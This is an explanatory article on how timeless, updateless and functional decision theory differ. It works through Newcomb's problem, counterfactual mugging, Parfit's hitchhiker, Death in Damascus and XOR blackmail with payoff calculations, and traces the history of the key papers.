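# Updateless, Timeless and Functional Decision Theory: How They Differ and What They Share

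## The three theories and the problem they answer

Timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are three closely related theories of rational choice. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky set out TDT in a 2010 paper, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented FDT in 2017. All three treat a choice as the output of a decision procedure. The same procedure, or a good model of it, may also be running elsewhere, such as in a psychological twin or in the mind of someone trying to predict the agent's choice. An agent who follows any of these theories chooses as if settling the procedure's output in all those places at once. The theories grew out of dissatisfaction with the two leading theories in academic philosophy, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT).

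All five theories share the same basic arithmetic. For each act, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each (its "utility") by how probable it would be if she took that act, and adds up the products:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The sum is the act's expected utility, and the agent takes the act with the highest sum. The theories disagree about how to read the "if". An EDT agent reads it as ordinary conditional probability, asking how likely the outcome is given the news that she took the act. A CDT agent reads it as a question about effects, and lets only the things her act would cause differ between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls this dependence "causal rather than merely evidential". MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) says more briefly that EDT picks the most auspicious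 action and CDT the one with the best effects. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked.) The two readings usually give the same answer, because the things that correlate with an act are mostly the things it causes.

### Newcomb's problem

They recommend different choices in a puzzle that Robert Nozick brought to philosophers' attention in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the following version. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already left. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

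| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes. Her choice can't change what the predictor has already done, so the probability that box B is full is the same number p whichever option she considers. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the CDT agent typically finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

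An EDT agent takes one box. Given that she one-boxes, the predictor has probably foreseen it, and her expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000, evidently a slip.) Given that she two-boxes, her expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The calculation assumes that she was not already certain what she would do, since nobody can condition on an event of probability zero.

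EDT agents end up richer, but that alone does not show that they are right. Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that we shouldn't think less of a rational agent for meeting a predictor who punishes people like her. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably leaving the $1,000 behind. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the game is rigged. It may not persuade a committed two-boxer, who grants that one-boxers get rich but still sees no reason for an agent already facing the boxes to leave money behind.

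EDT has its own problem case, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. A standard EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. But refraining doesn't change whether she has it, so she gives up $1,000 for no benefit. A CDT agent considers only the effects of her choice, so she smokes.

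So the agent who does best across both problems one-boxes and smokes, but neither standard theory leads to both choices. Defenders of EDT have devised versions under which the agent smokes, but she then takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently one-box and smoke, since in each problem a process she can't influence determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to accept a sure thousand.

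Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment about binding commitments. A CDT agent will eagerly bind herself to one-boxing if she can do so before the predictor makes a prediction, because the commitment then causes the box to be full. But she will decline to bind herself not to smoke, even if she can do so before the cancer develops. So even a causal decision theorist should accept that the two problems differ in a relevant way.

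For Yudkowsky and Soares, the two problems differ because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. An FDT agent facing the boxes supposes that her decision function outputs "one-box". The predictor's model of that function then gives the same answer 99 times in 100, so the box is 99% likely to be full and one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. If she supposes that the output is "two-box", the expected value is $11,000. An EDT agent gets the same numbers by a different method, but the two methods recommend different acts in the smoking problem. The FDT agent's chance of cancer is the same whichever output she supposes, so she smokes and gains the $1,000.

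She still takes only one box even when she knows that she is a one-boxer and is therefore 99% sure that the million is there. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to suppose that her decision function had given a different output, and under that supposition the box is probably empty.

### Prior, updating and policy

In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing that indicates what box B contains before she decides. The three newer theories begin to differ once she does make such an observation, and describing them requires some terminology.

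A commuter is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Before looking outside, she gives rain a probability of 30%, which is her *prior*. She knows that the sky is dark on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones. When she sees a dark sky, she revises the probability of rain to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%. Replacing the prior with probabilities conditioned on what she has observed is called *updating*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, such as "umbrella if the sky is dark, none if it is clear". With two possible observations and two acts, she has four policies.

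She can go about the decision in two ways. Say that carrying the umbrella costs her 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked costs 4. If she updates first and then picks an act, a dark sky makes leaving the umbrella at home cost about 2.5 on average, so she takes it. A clear sky brings the chance of rain down to about 10% and the average cost of leaving it to about 0.4, so she leaves it. Or she can stay in bed with her eyes shut and rank the four policies by the prior:

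| Policy | Expected cost by the prior |
|---|---|
| Umbrella only if dark | 0.62 |
| Always | 1.00 |
| Never | 1.20 |
| Umbrella only if clear | 1.58 |

Under the winning policy, she does what she would have done by updating. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) makes the same point with balls drawn from an urn, showing that an agent who never explicitly updates can still reproduce the effect of Bayesian reasoning where the situation calls for it.

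The agreement holds because what the commuter would have done under a clear sky makes no difference to what happens to her under a dark one. If somebody instead hands out rewards in one situation based on a prediction of what the agent would do in another, the best policy judged by the prior can include an act that looks like a loss to anyone who has updated. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009.

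### The theories in brief

In **timeless decision theory**, an agent chooses as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation she implements, and so the output of every other instance or simulation of it. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) does this by extending causal diagrams to represent uncertainty about correlated computations, and it treats the agent as one of those computations. She updates on her observations before she calculates expected utility, as the Alignment Forum's entry on the theory explains.

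In **updateless decision theory**, the agent does not update on her observations before choosing. In Dai's first version, she is a program S that has received an input X, and she considers what would happen across all the possible worlds she cares about if S returned each possible output on X. In his revised version, she picks the policy that is best according to her prior, then takes the action it assigns to her actual observation.

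In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation of **functional decision theory**, the agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" She reasons much as a CDT agent does, except that she supposes a change in the output of her decision function rather than in her physical act. Whatever depends on that function changes too, including other people's predictions of her. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

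### The order of the texts

TDT is the oldest of the three as an idea, but UDT was written up first. During 2009, people on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started that February, argued about a "timeless decision theory" that he had mentioned but not published. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* appeared there on 13 August, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai explained that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he had tried to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own. One commenter on the post asked, with some exasperation, what people who used the abbreviation "TDT" thought they were talking about. The post doesn't use the word "updateless", a name that came later.

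Within a week, Yudkowsky (2009) responded with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a well-read person could rebuild the theory. He remarked that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of its open problems. His full paper followed in 2010. On 18 February 2010, Dai published his revision of UDT, now called UDT 1.1. The agent in his original version chose an output only for the input she had actually received, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that such an agent can fail to coordinate with herself. UDT 1.1 fixes this by having the agent choose a whole policy.

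The name FDT appeared seven years later. MIRI announced Soares and Levinstein (2017), *Cheating Death in Damascus*, on 18 March 2017, and Yudkowsky and Soares posted *Functional Decision Theory* on 13 October. They had drafted the October paper first, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* grew out of material cut from its early drafts, according to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of *Functional Decision Theory*. The Journal of Philosophy published a revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in May 2020, with the names reversed, as Levinstein and Soares (2020).

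Soares and Levinstein briefly describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's UDT and a successor to Yudkowsky's TDT. MIRI's March 2017 announcement, *New paper*, adds that TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". It also says that FDT got a new name because "UDT" had come to cover many different ideas, and FDT was meant to be an umbrella term that captured much of their common ground with fewer philosophical commitments.

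Not everyone involved would describe the relationship between the theories this way. Dai turned down an invitation to co-author the FDT paper. Soares recalls, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI reports in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, that Dai did not endorse the paper's focus on causal diagrams and hoped for something closer to evidential conditioning. In the same conversation, Abram Demski, also of MIRI, held that FDT may or may not be updateless and that an FDT agent who updates is basically a TDT agent. Bensinger thought the name was never meant to cover TDT. So "generalization of UDT" is a fair description of the core idea, choosing the output of one's own procedure. It fits less well the FDT paper's method for working out what follows from an output, which is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Dai's.

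Scott Garrabrant, another participant, suggested that the heart of FDT is the thought that "I am an algorithm" rather than a physical object. TDT, UDT and FDT agree on that much, and three questions remain on which they can differ:

- What does an observation do to the calculation? It may rule out possible worlds before the agent starts reckoning, or it may only tell her which input her procedure has received.
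- Does she choose an act or a policy? Dai changed his answer between 2009 and 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares write their formula for acts and say in a footnote that they prefer policies.
- What varies with the choice? Each theory needs some way of working out what else would be different if a fixed procedure had given another output, and Dai's evidential approach and Yudkowsky's causal diagrams are rival ways of doing it.

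## What each theory does with an observation

### Counterfactual mugging

A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 if the coin had landed heads. The agent knows the rules. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the $100.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* has this as a short computer program. The agent starts with a balance of $100. On heads, the program runs her decision procedure S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it asks the predictor what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". With a perfect predictor, the balances come out like this:

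| | Heads | Tails | Expected balance by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent who updates on heads considers only the first column, so she refuses to pay, while an agent who uses the prior considers the last column and pays.

Paying can be worth more than refusing even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose she is right with probability r, whether the agent would pay or refuse. Paying is then worth ½ × $0 + ½ × ($100 + $10,000r), or $50 + $5,000r. Refusing is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × ($100 + $10,000(1 − r)), or $5,100 − $5,000r. Paying is worth more once r is above 50.5%. The threshold is this low because the prize is a hundred times the payment. With a prize of $200, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

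### Evidence without updating

Dai's urn example shows how an agent can learn from what she sees without updating. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the color drawn. Her input is the record of the draws so far. If the first ball was red, four of the remaining nine are red, so an agent who updates will answer 4/9.

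Dai's agent reaches 4/9 too. She asks which output on the input "red" would do best on average across every order in which the balls might come out. Half of those orders begin with a white ball. In them her output on "red" never comes into play, so they add the same amount to the average whatever she picks. In the other half, the second ball is red 4/9 of the time. An output of p therefore contributes

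½ × [4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p)]

to her average score, and this is highest at p = 4/9. Updating would have deleted the orders that begin with white and scaled up the rest. That only removes the ½ at the front, which has no bearing on the best p.

Dai says an agent can leave a possible world out of its calculation if that world meets two conditions: S never runs there on the input the agent has received, and nothing there depends logically on what S returns for that input. The orders that begin with white meet both conditions. In counterfactual mugging, the tails world fails the second. Even if nobody there ever runs S on "heads", the $10,000 depends on what S would have returned, so the agent has to include that world.

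### Where TDT conditions

A few weeks before Dai's post, Yudkowsky had described the same kind of offer in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, with $1,000 at stake against $1,000,000. He thought the agent should obviously pay, since anyone who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to pay. But he had no general theory that gave this answer. "I already know that the coin came up heads", he wrote, so he knew he wouldn't get the million. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, but he had no good formal way to express that.

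The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* shows where the trouble comes from. A TDT agent takes the act A that maximizes

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The arrow marks a counterfactual: outcome O would follow if her computation yielded A. She works this out by "surgery" on a causal diagram, setting the node for her computation's output to A and recalculating everything downstream. What she already knows goes to the right of the bar, under "rest of universe". In Yudkowsky's verbal version, she conditions on the known initial conditions of her computation and computes the counterfactuals by surgery on its output. The 2010 paper describes the procedure informally and postpones the formal algorithm because Yudkowsky wanted to add further steps first, so the one-line formula is the more exact guide.

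In counterfactual mugging, the TDT agent knows that the coin landed heads. Her output doesn't influence the coin, so it is still heads whichever output she supposes. Paying leaves her with $0 and refusing leaves her with $100, so by this formula she refuses.

But she doesn't always go wrong when she has already seen how things turned out, as Parfit's hitchhiker shows. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, and an EDT agent would see being $1,000 poorer as bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves without them.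 In the desert, the expected cost is $10,990 for an agent who will pay on arrival and $990,000 for one who won't.

Yudkowsky states in both of his 2009 posts that TDT handles this case. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* gives the reasoning (Arbital is a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found). Even without an updateless feature, the agent reasons that if her algorithm for what to do in the city had output "refuse", she would have died in the desert. She knows she is in the city, but she got there because of the driver's judgment of her, which depends on the output she is now supposing to be different. Her arrival is therefore downstream of the surgery, unlike the coin toss.

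The transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. It is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. The rule needs that last condition because, as Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out, some agent might take both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty, and then no prediction of the agent's actual choice could come true. According to the same page, a TDT agent who sees that box B is full takes only that box, because it would have been empty if the agent's algorithm had output "take both". The page adds that TDT without the updateless feature happens to get the highest score here, but doesn't on this class of problems in general.

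Yudkowsky and Arbital agree about the hitchhiker, and Arbital extends the verdict to the transparent boxes. The two sources are hardly independent, though, and the verdict depends on the order of two steps. If the agent conditions on what she sees, then performs the surgery and recalculates everything downstream, the full box can become empty in her hypothetical. If she performs the surgery first and then holds the observation fixed, the box is full whatever she supposes, and she takes the extra $1,000. A reader of MIRI's later criticism of TDT for conditioning on observations could easily expect the second result.

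According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an updating TDT agent does well when her payoff depends only on what she does given the inputs she actually receives. The hitchhiker is in this position because her fate depends on what she does in the city, and she is already there when she chooses. An updateless agent can also do well when her payoff depends on what she would have done given some other input. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who saw tails receives the $10,000 because of what she would have done if she had seen heads.

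### FDT's equation

In FDT, an observation plays a different part in the formula. Here are Yudkowsky and Soares's rules for CDT and FDT, the second of which is their equation (4), slightly simplified:

CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is the expected value of V, the agent's utility. P is her probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for surgery. A CDT agent performs surgery on her physical act and conditions on x, which means she discards every possibility in which she would have observed something else. In the FDT rule, x appears only in the name of the variable. The model contains one variable for what her decision function outputs on seeing a full box and another for what it outputs on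 seeing an empty one. She uses her observation to choose which variable to operate on and leaves her probabilities unchanged.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to the transparent boxes with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Let q be the probability that the agent would take both boxes if she saw box B empty. She actually sees it full, so she operates on the "full" variable.

- Suppose that it outputs "one-box". With probability 99%, the predictor foresees this, the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. Otherwise the box is empty, and she gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is $990,000 + $10q.
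- Suppose that it outputs "two-box". With probability 1%, the predictor errs, the box is full and the agent gets $1,001,000. Otherwise the box is empty, and she again gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is $10,010 + $990q.

One-boxing wins by more than $979,000 whatever q is. (The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00".) The agent can see the million dollars throughout. She reasons that she is running the procedure for full boxes, that the predictor has modeled this same procedure, and that if the procedure outputs "two-box" she will probably never get to run it.

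At one point the paper's text also includes "OBS = full" as a condition in the expectation that the FDT agent is supposed to maximize. Taken literally, this would reverse the answer, because it excludes every case in which the box is empty, including the 99% of cases that count against two-boxing. The agent would then compare $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,001,000 for two-boxing, the same comparison that leads CDT and EDT agents to take both boxes. The condition looks like a slip, since the sums above keep the empty-box cases and equation (4) doesn't include it.

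Many people who would pay the driver would still take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares find this inconsistent, since in each case the agent gives up $1,000 after receiving a benefit that depended on a prediction that she would. They suspect that people answer differently because of the framing, since one story has money in plain view and the other has a person dying in the desert and a debt to whoever saved her. They also note that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, while an FDT agent would have no use for one. With her eyes open, the EDT agent takes both boxes and can expect about $11,000. If she can't see into box B and the predictor goes by what she does blindfolded, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes one box and expects $990,000.

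FDT is updateless with respect to x. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their FDT agent "does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution". Counterfactual mugging is not among the paper's nine numbered dilemmas, but the equation applies to it. If P gives heads a probability of one half and "heads" comes in as x, the agent calculates that paying is worth $5,050 and refusing $100, so she pays. But the equation doesn't specify what P should already contain. When Yudkowsky and Soares describe in general how an agent might follow any of the three theories they compare, they allow her world-model to be a distribution "updated on her observations thus far". If she has already built the result of the toss into P, the same equation gives $0 for paying and $100 for refusing, so she refuses. This fits Demski's view that FDT may or may not be updateless. To get the updateless answer, an agent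 has to keep P as her prior and bring in everything she has learned through x.

### Acts and policies

An agent can decline to update without choosing a whole policy. An agent who follows equation (4) does not update, but like the agent in Dai's first version, she picks an output only for the input she has received. To decide what to do about a full box, she therefore needs a guess about what she would do with an empty one, which is where the q in the sums above comes from. In that problem, the guess made no difference to her choice.

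Dai's revision of February 2010, subtitled "Fixing a Bug in UDT1", deals with cases where it changes the outcome. In his example, two copies of an agent earn money only if they choose differently. A commenter in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong thread, gives a version with colored rooms. Two people who run the same decision procedure wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and each presses button A or button B. If they press different buttons, both get $100.

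The agent in the red room first tries choosing one output at a time. Let b be the probability that her procedure outputs A in the blue room. Pressing A is worth $100 × (1 − b), and pressing B is worth $100 × b. The rooms are symmetric, so she has no reason to set b above or below one half, and each button is worth $50. She needs some way to break the tie, such as taking the first button in alphabetical order. Her copy in the blue room goes through the same steps and breaks the tie the same way, so both press A and get nothing. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because she then expects her copy to match her whichever button she presses, and both buttons look worthless.

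Under UDT 1.1, she ranks policies instead:

| Policy | Each person gets |
|---|---|
| A in both rooms | $0 |
| A in the red room, B in the blue room | $100 |
| B in the red room, A in the blue room | $100 |
| B in both rooms | $0 |

The two middle rows still tie, but now it does no harm that the copies break ties the same way. Both choose the first of the two winning policies, and each then looks at her walls to see which button that policy assigns to her.

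Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in footnote 7, where they explain that the agent in their preferred version of FDT compares policies, which matters in "certain multi-agent dilemmas" but nowhere in their paper. In footnote 16 they add that this version operates on the decision function as a whole. They set it aside to keep the exposition simple because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only with several agents.

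One participant in the LessWrong thread called the published version a downgrade from UDT 1.1 and thought the footnote was wrong. Soares replied that he knew of no case that needed the 1.1 change and didn't involve "some sort of multi-agent coordination". He added that much of what he once credited to choosing policies is due to not updating. Others then offered cases with a single agent. In one, she wakes up in a red or blue room, presses one of two buttons, and gets $100 if a predictor expects that she would have pressed the other button in the other room. In another, a predictor who doesn't know whether some fact O is 0 or 1 forecasts the probability that the agent takes act 1 in each case, p₀ if O is 0 and p₁ if O is 1. Her utility is p₀ − 100(p₀ − p₁)².

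If she takes act 1 in both cases, and the predictor foresees it, she gets 1. If she takes act 0 in both, she gets 0. If she takes act 1 only when O is 0, she gets −99, and if she takes it only when O is 1, she gets −100. So an agent who expects to take act 0 in the other case does best to take act 0 in this one too, and she gets 0. An agent who chooses a policy for both cases at once takes act 1 in both and gets 1.

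These examples seem to show that the problem can arise with a single decision-maker. Whether they refute the footnote depends on whether an agent and an accurate prediction of her count as two agents. The commenter who proposed the colored rooms held that coordination, amnesia and prediction all raise the same problem. If so, the footnote is worded narrowly, but its main point still holds.

| Theory | What an observation does | What the agent chooses | Does she pay in counterfactual mugging? |
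|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | Updates her model before the surgery | An act | No |
| UDT (2009) | Tells her which input she is choosing for | An output for that input | Yes |
| UDT 1.1 (2010) | Picks out an act from a policy she chose by the prior | A policy | Yes |
| FDT, equation (4) | Tells her which variable to operate on | An act | Yes, if P is her prior |
| FDT, as its authors prefer it | Picks out an act from the chosen policy | A policy | Yes, if P is her prior |

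## What is supposed to depend on the choice

All of these calculations let the prediction vary with the agent's choice and hold the coin toss fixed. Each theory therefore needs an account of what varies with a choice and what doesn't.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their account with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although neither calculator affects the other. The displays would still match if the calculators differed in design, or if aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves had built one on the far side of the universe. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behavior *subjunctively depends* on that function.

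Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, so she would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone doesn't count. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo are both pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Newcomb's predictor resembles the Tokyo calculator, and the smoking lesion resembles the matching color. A fallible predictor is like a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes, so the dependence is weaker but still exists.

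In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) distinguish FDT from CDT by what the agent holds fixed. A CDT agent holds fixed everything that isn't downstream of her act, while an FDT agent holds fixed everything that isn't downstream of her decision procedure.

The three theories apply this idea differently. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on TDT starts from ordinary causal diagrams, which can't represent the calculators properly. Once such a diagram fixes the initial physical state of both machines, it treats their displays as independent, but a person who hasn't done the sum still expects them to match. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the abstract computation, with arrows to the physical processes that carry it out. The agent's own decision also has such a node, and she performs her surgery on it.

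In Dai's UDT, the agent considers the "logical consequences" of her program returning a given output, without using a diagram. She judges them by what Dai calls "mathematical intuition", but he doesn't specify how that intuition works, so the theory has no method for working out what the consequences are.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and adjusts the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which it is true, but they don't know how to define one. Instead, they give the agent a graph of how logical facts affect everything else, and she intervenes on her function's output, as in their equation (4). They note that some functional decision theorists would rather condition on the output, but nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work when the condition is logically false. Judea Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation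 and experiment. There is no similar method for inferring subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularized a problem in which the kind of dependence a theory uses makes a large difference. Death has an appointment book that lists where he will collect each person, based on perfect predictions. He meets an agent in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. She survives only if she and Death are in different cities, and she values survival at $1,000,000.

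| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed. Let p be her probability that he will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000, and fleeing is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Because Death predicts perfectly, p is also her probability that she will stay.

Suppose she is 90% sure that she will stay. Staying then looks worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she resolves to flee. But now Death is probably in Aleppo, and staying looks better. James Joyce's solution is for her to keep revising her probabilities until the two acts look equally good. This happens when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay, and each act looks worth $499,500. If she then decides by a mental coin toss that Death can foresee, almost half the time she pays $1,000 to flee and dies anyway.

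Arif Ahmed's variation makes the trouble worse. For $1, someone offers her a truly random coin, whose fall even Death can't predict. If she lets it decide between staying and fleeing, her chance of survival rises from zero to 50%. But by CDT's reckoning, the coin is worth the average of staying and fleeing, minus the dollar. That average is $499,500 whatever p is, and the better of the two acts is never worth less, so she declines. (Yudkowsky and Soares value the toss at $500,500 because they count staying as a gain of $1,000 instead of counting fleeing as a loss.)

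An FDT agent supposes that her function outputs "stay". The book then lists "Damascus", and she gets $0. If it outputs "flee", the book lists "Aleppo", and she gets −$1,000, so she stays. If she is offered the coin, she calculates that buying it is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499, so she buys it.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Wolfgang Schwarz writes that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong. Still, refusing the coin seems harder to defend than taking both of Newcomb's boxes. A two-boxer can say that, given what was inside the boxes, she left with more than she would have got from one. But wherever Death turned out to be, the coin would have given the agent who refused it an even chance of surviving, and her own choice gave her none.

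FDT's answer doesn't require the agent to ignore Death's warning. She can update on it first and still calculate $0 for staying and −$1,000 for fleeing, so a TDT agent also stays. An EDT agent stays too, because she conditions on each act and finds that she dies either way. Declining to update wouldn't help the CDT agent, because the appointment is already in the book and she would still treat it as fixed.

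Arbital's *Death in Damascus* raises a further question for an updateless agent: how does Death decide whom to warn? He can't warn everyone who is about to die, since someone due to die in Damascus might then flee to Aleppo and survive. Suppose he speaks only to people who will die even after hearing him. Arbital describes two possible rules for everyone else.

- **Rule K:** Death keeps quiet, and anyone due to die still dies. A person disposed to flee is then vulnerable to fatal events in Aleppo, after a warning, and to those in Damascus, without one. A person disposed to stay is vulnerable only in Damascus, so staying is the better policy.
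- **Rule L:** Death keeps quiet and spares the person. The best policy on hearing a warning is then to go somewhere very safe, such as near the emergency room of a good hospital. Anyone who hears the warning will die there all the same, but people with this policy seldom hear it.

The agent needs a prior over the two rules before she can choose. Updatelessness matters here because her policy affects whether she meets Death. Yudkowsky and Soares's version starts with the meeting and leaves out that effect.

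### The argument of *Cheating Death in Damascus*

Soares and Levinstein built their paper around unstable problems like this one because philosophers disagree so much about Newcomb's problem. They hoped to find cases in which nearly everyone would share an intuition, and to use them against both CDT and EDT. They grant that the random coin counts only against the versions of CDT that Joyce and Frank Arntzenius defend. They offer Death on Olympus as a case against all standard versions. In it, the agent can go to either city for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000, and dying on Olympus brings a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

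| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Olympus pays least in every column, so a CDT agent never climbs it. But Death is always where she is, so she gets $0 in either city and would have got $500 on the mountain. FDT and EDT agents both climb. The case has much the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a dominated act also leaves people richer. Anyone who accepts two-boxing will probably also decline to climb.

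Two other cases show how much FDT's advice depends on the graph. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. She would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but she cares much more about staying alive. Soares and Levinstein treat psychopathy as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways. Whether she is a psychopath then depends on what her algorithm outputs, so she does not press the button. They acknowledge that one could instead model psychopathy as something that bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her actions.

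In Joyce's Murder Lesion, an agent is aiming a gun at a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot (80% do, against 10% of others) and certain to miss. The lesion can't change the output of a fixed mathematical function, so it must influence the act some other way. In Soares and Levinstein's version, some people shoot or hold fire automatically, and only the rest act on FDT's output. For them, shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT's output is "shoot". Other assumptions about how the lesion influences the act could give other answers.

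The paper treats observations as inputs to the agent's algorithm. The 2017 workshop draft just gives the algorithm an input, while the later journal submission specifies that this input may include the agent's probabilities, utilities and observations. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* announced that The Journal of Philosophy had accepted the paper. The drafts' abstract described EDT and CDT as facing "fatal counterexamples" and ended by noting that FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals. The published abstract drops the word "fatal" and that last sentence. The article still acknowledges the need for such a theory, in a passage Alexander Kocurek quotes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*.

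### XOR blackmail and the initial standpoint

Soares and Levinstein's main case against EDT is XOR blackmail, which Soares devised with Benja Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. Otherwise, the predictor sends nothing. The letter explains all this, and the agent has just received it.

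An EDT agent conditions on the letter, so she expects no termites and a $1,000 loss if she pays, and termites and a $1,000,000 loss if she refuses. She pays, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse. The FDT agent reasons that her output affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house is infested.

The same problem looks different to someone who ranks policies by the prior. Let p be the chance of termites before any letter arrives.

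| Policy | Termites (p) | No termites (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 |
| Refuse if it comes | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 |

Refusing is better by (1 − p) × $1,000. If p is 10%, it saves $900 on average. (Soares and Levinstein's formula gives a flat $1,000 because it subtracts the payment even when no letter comes.) An evidential agent could calculate this by ordinary conditioning, without subjunctive dependence, and she will refuse as long as her choice of policy isn't evidence about termites. A TDT agent also refuses. Although she updates on the letter, her surgery doesn't change the probability of termites.

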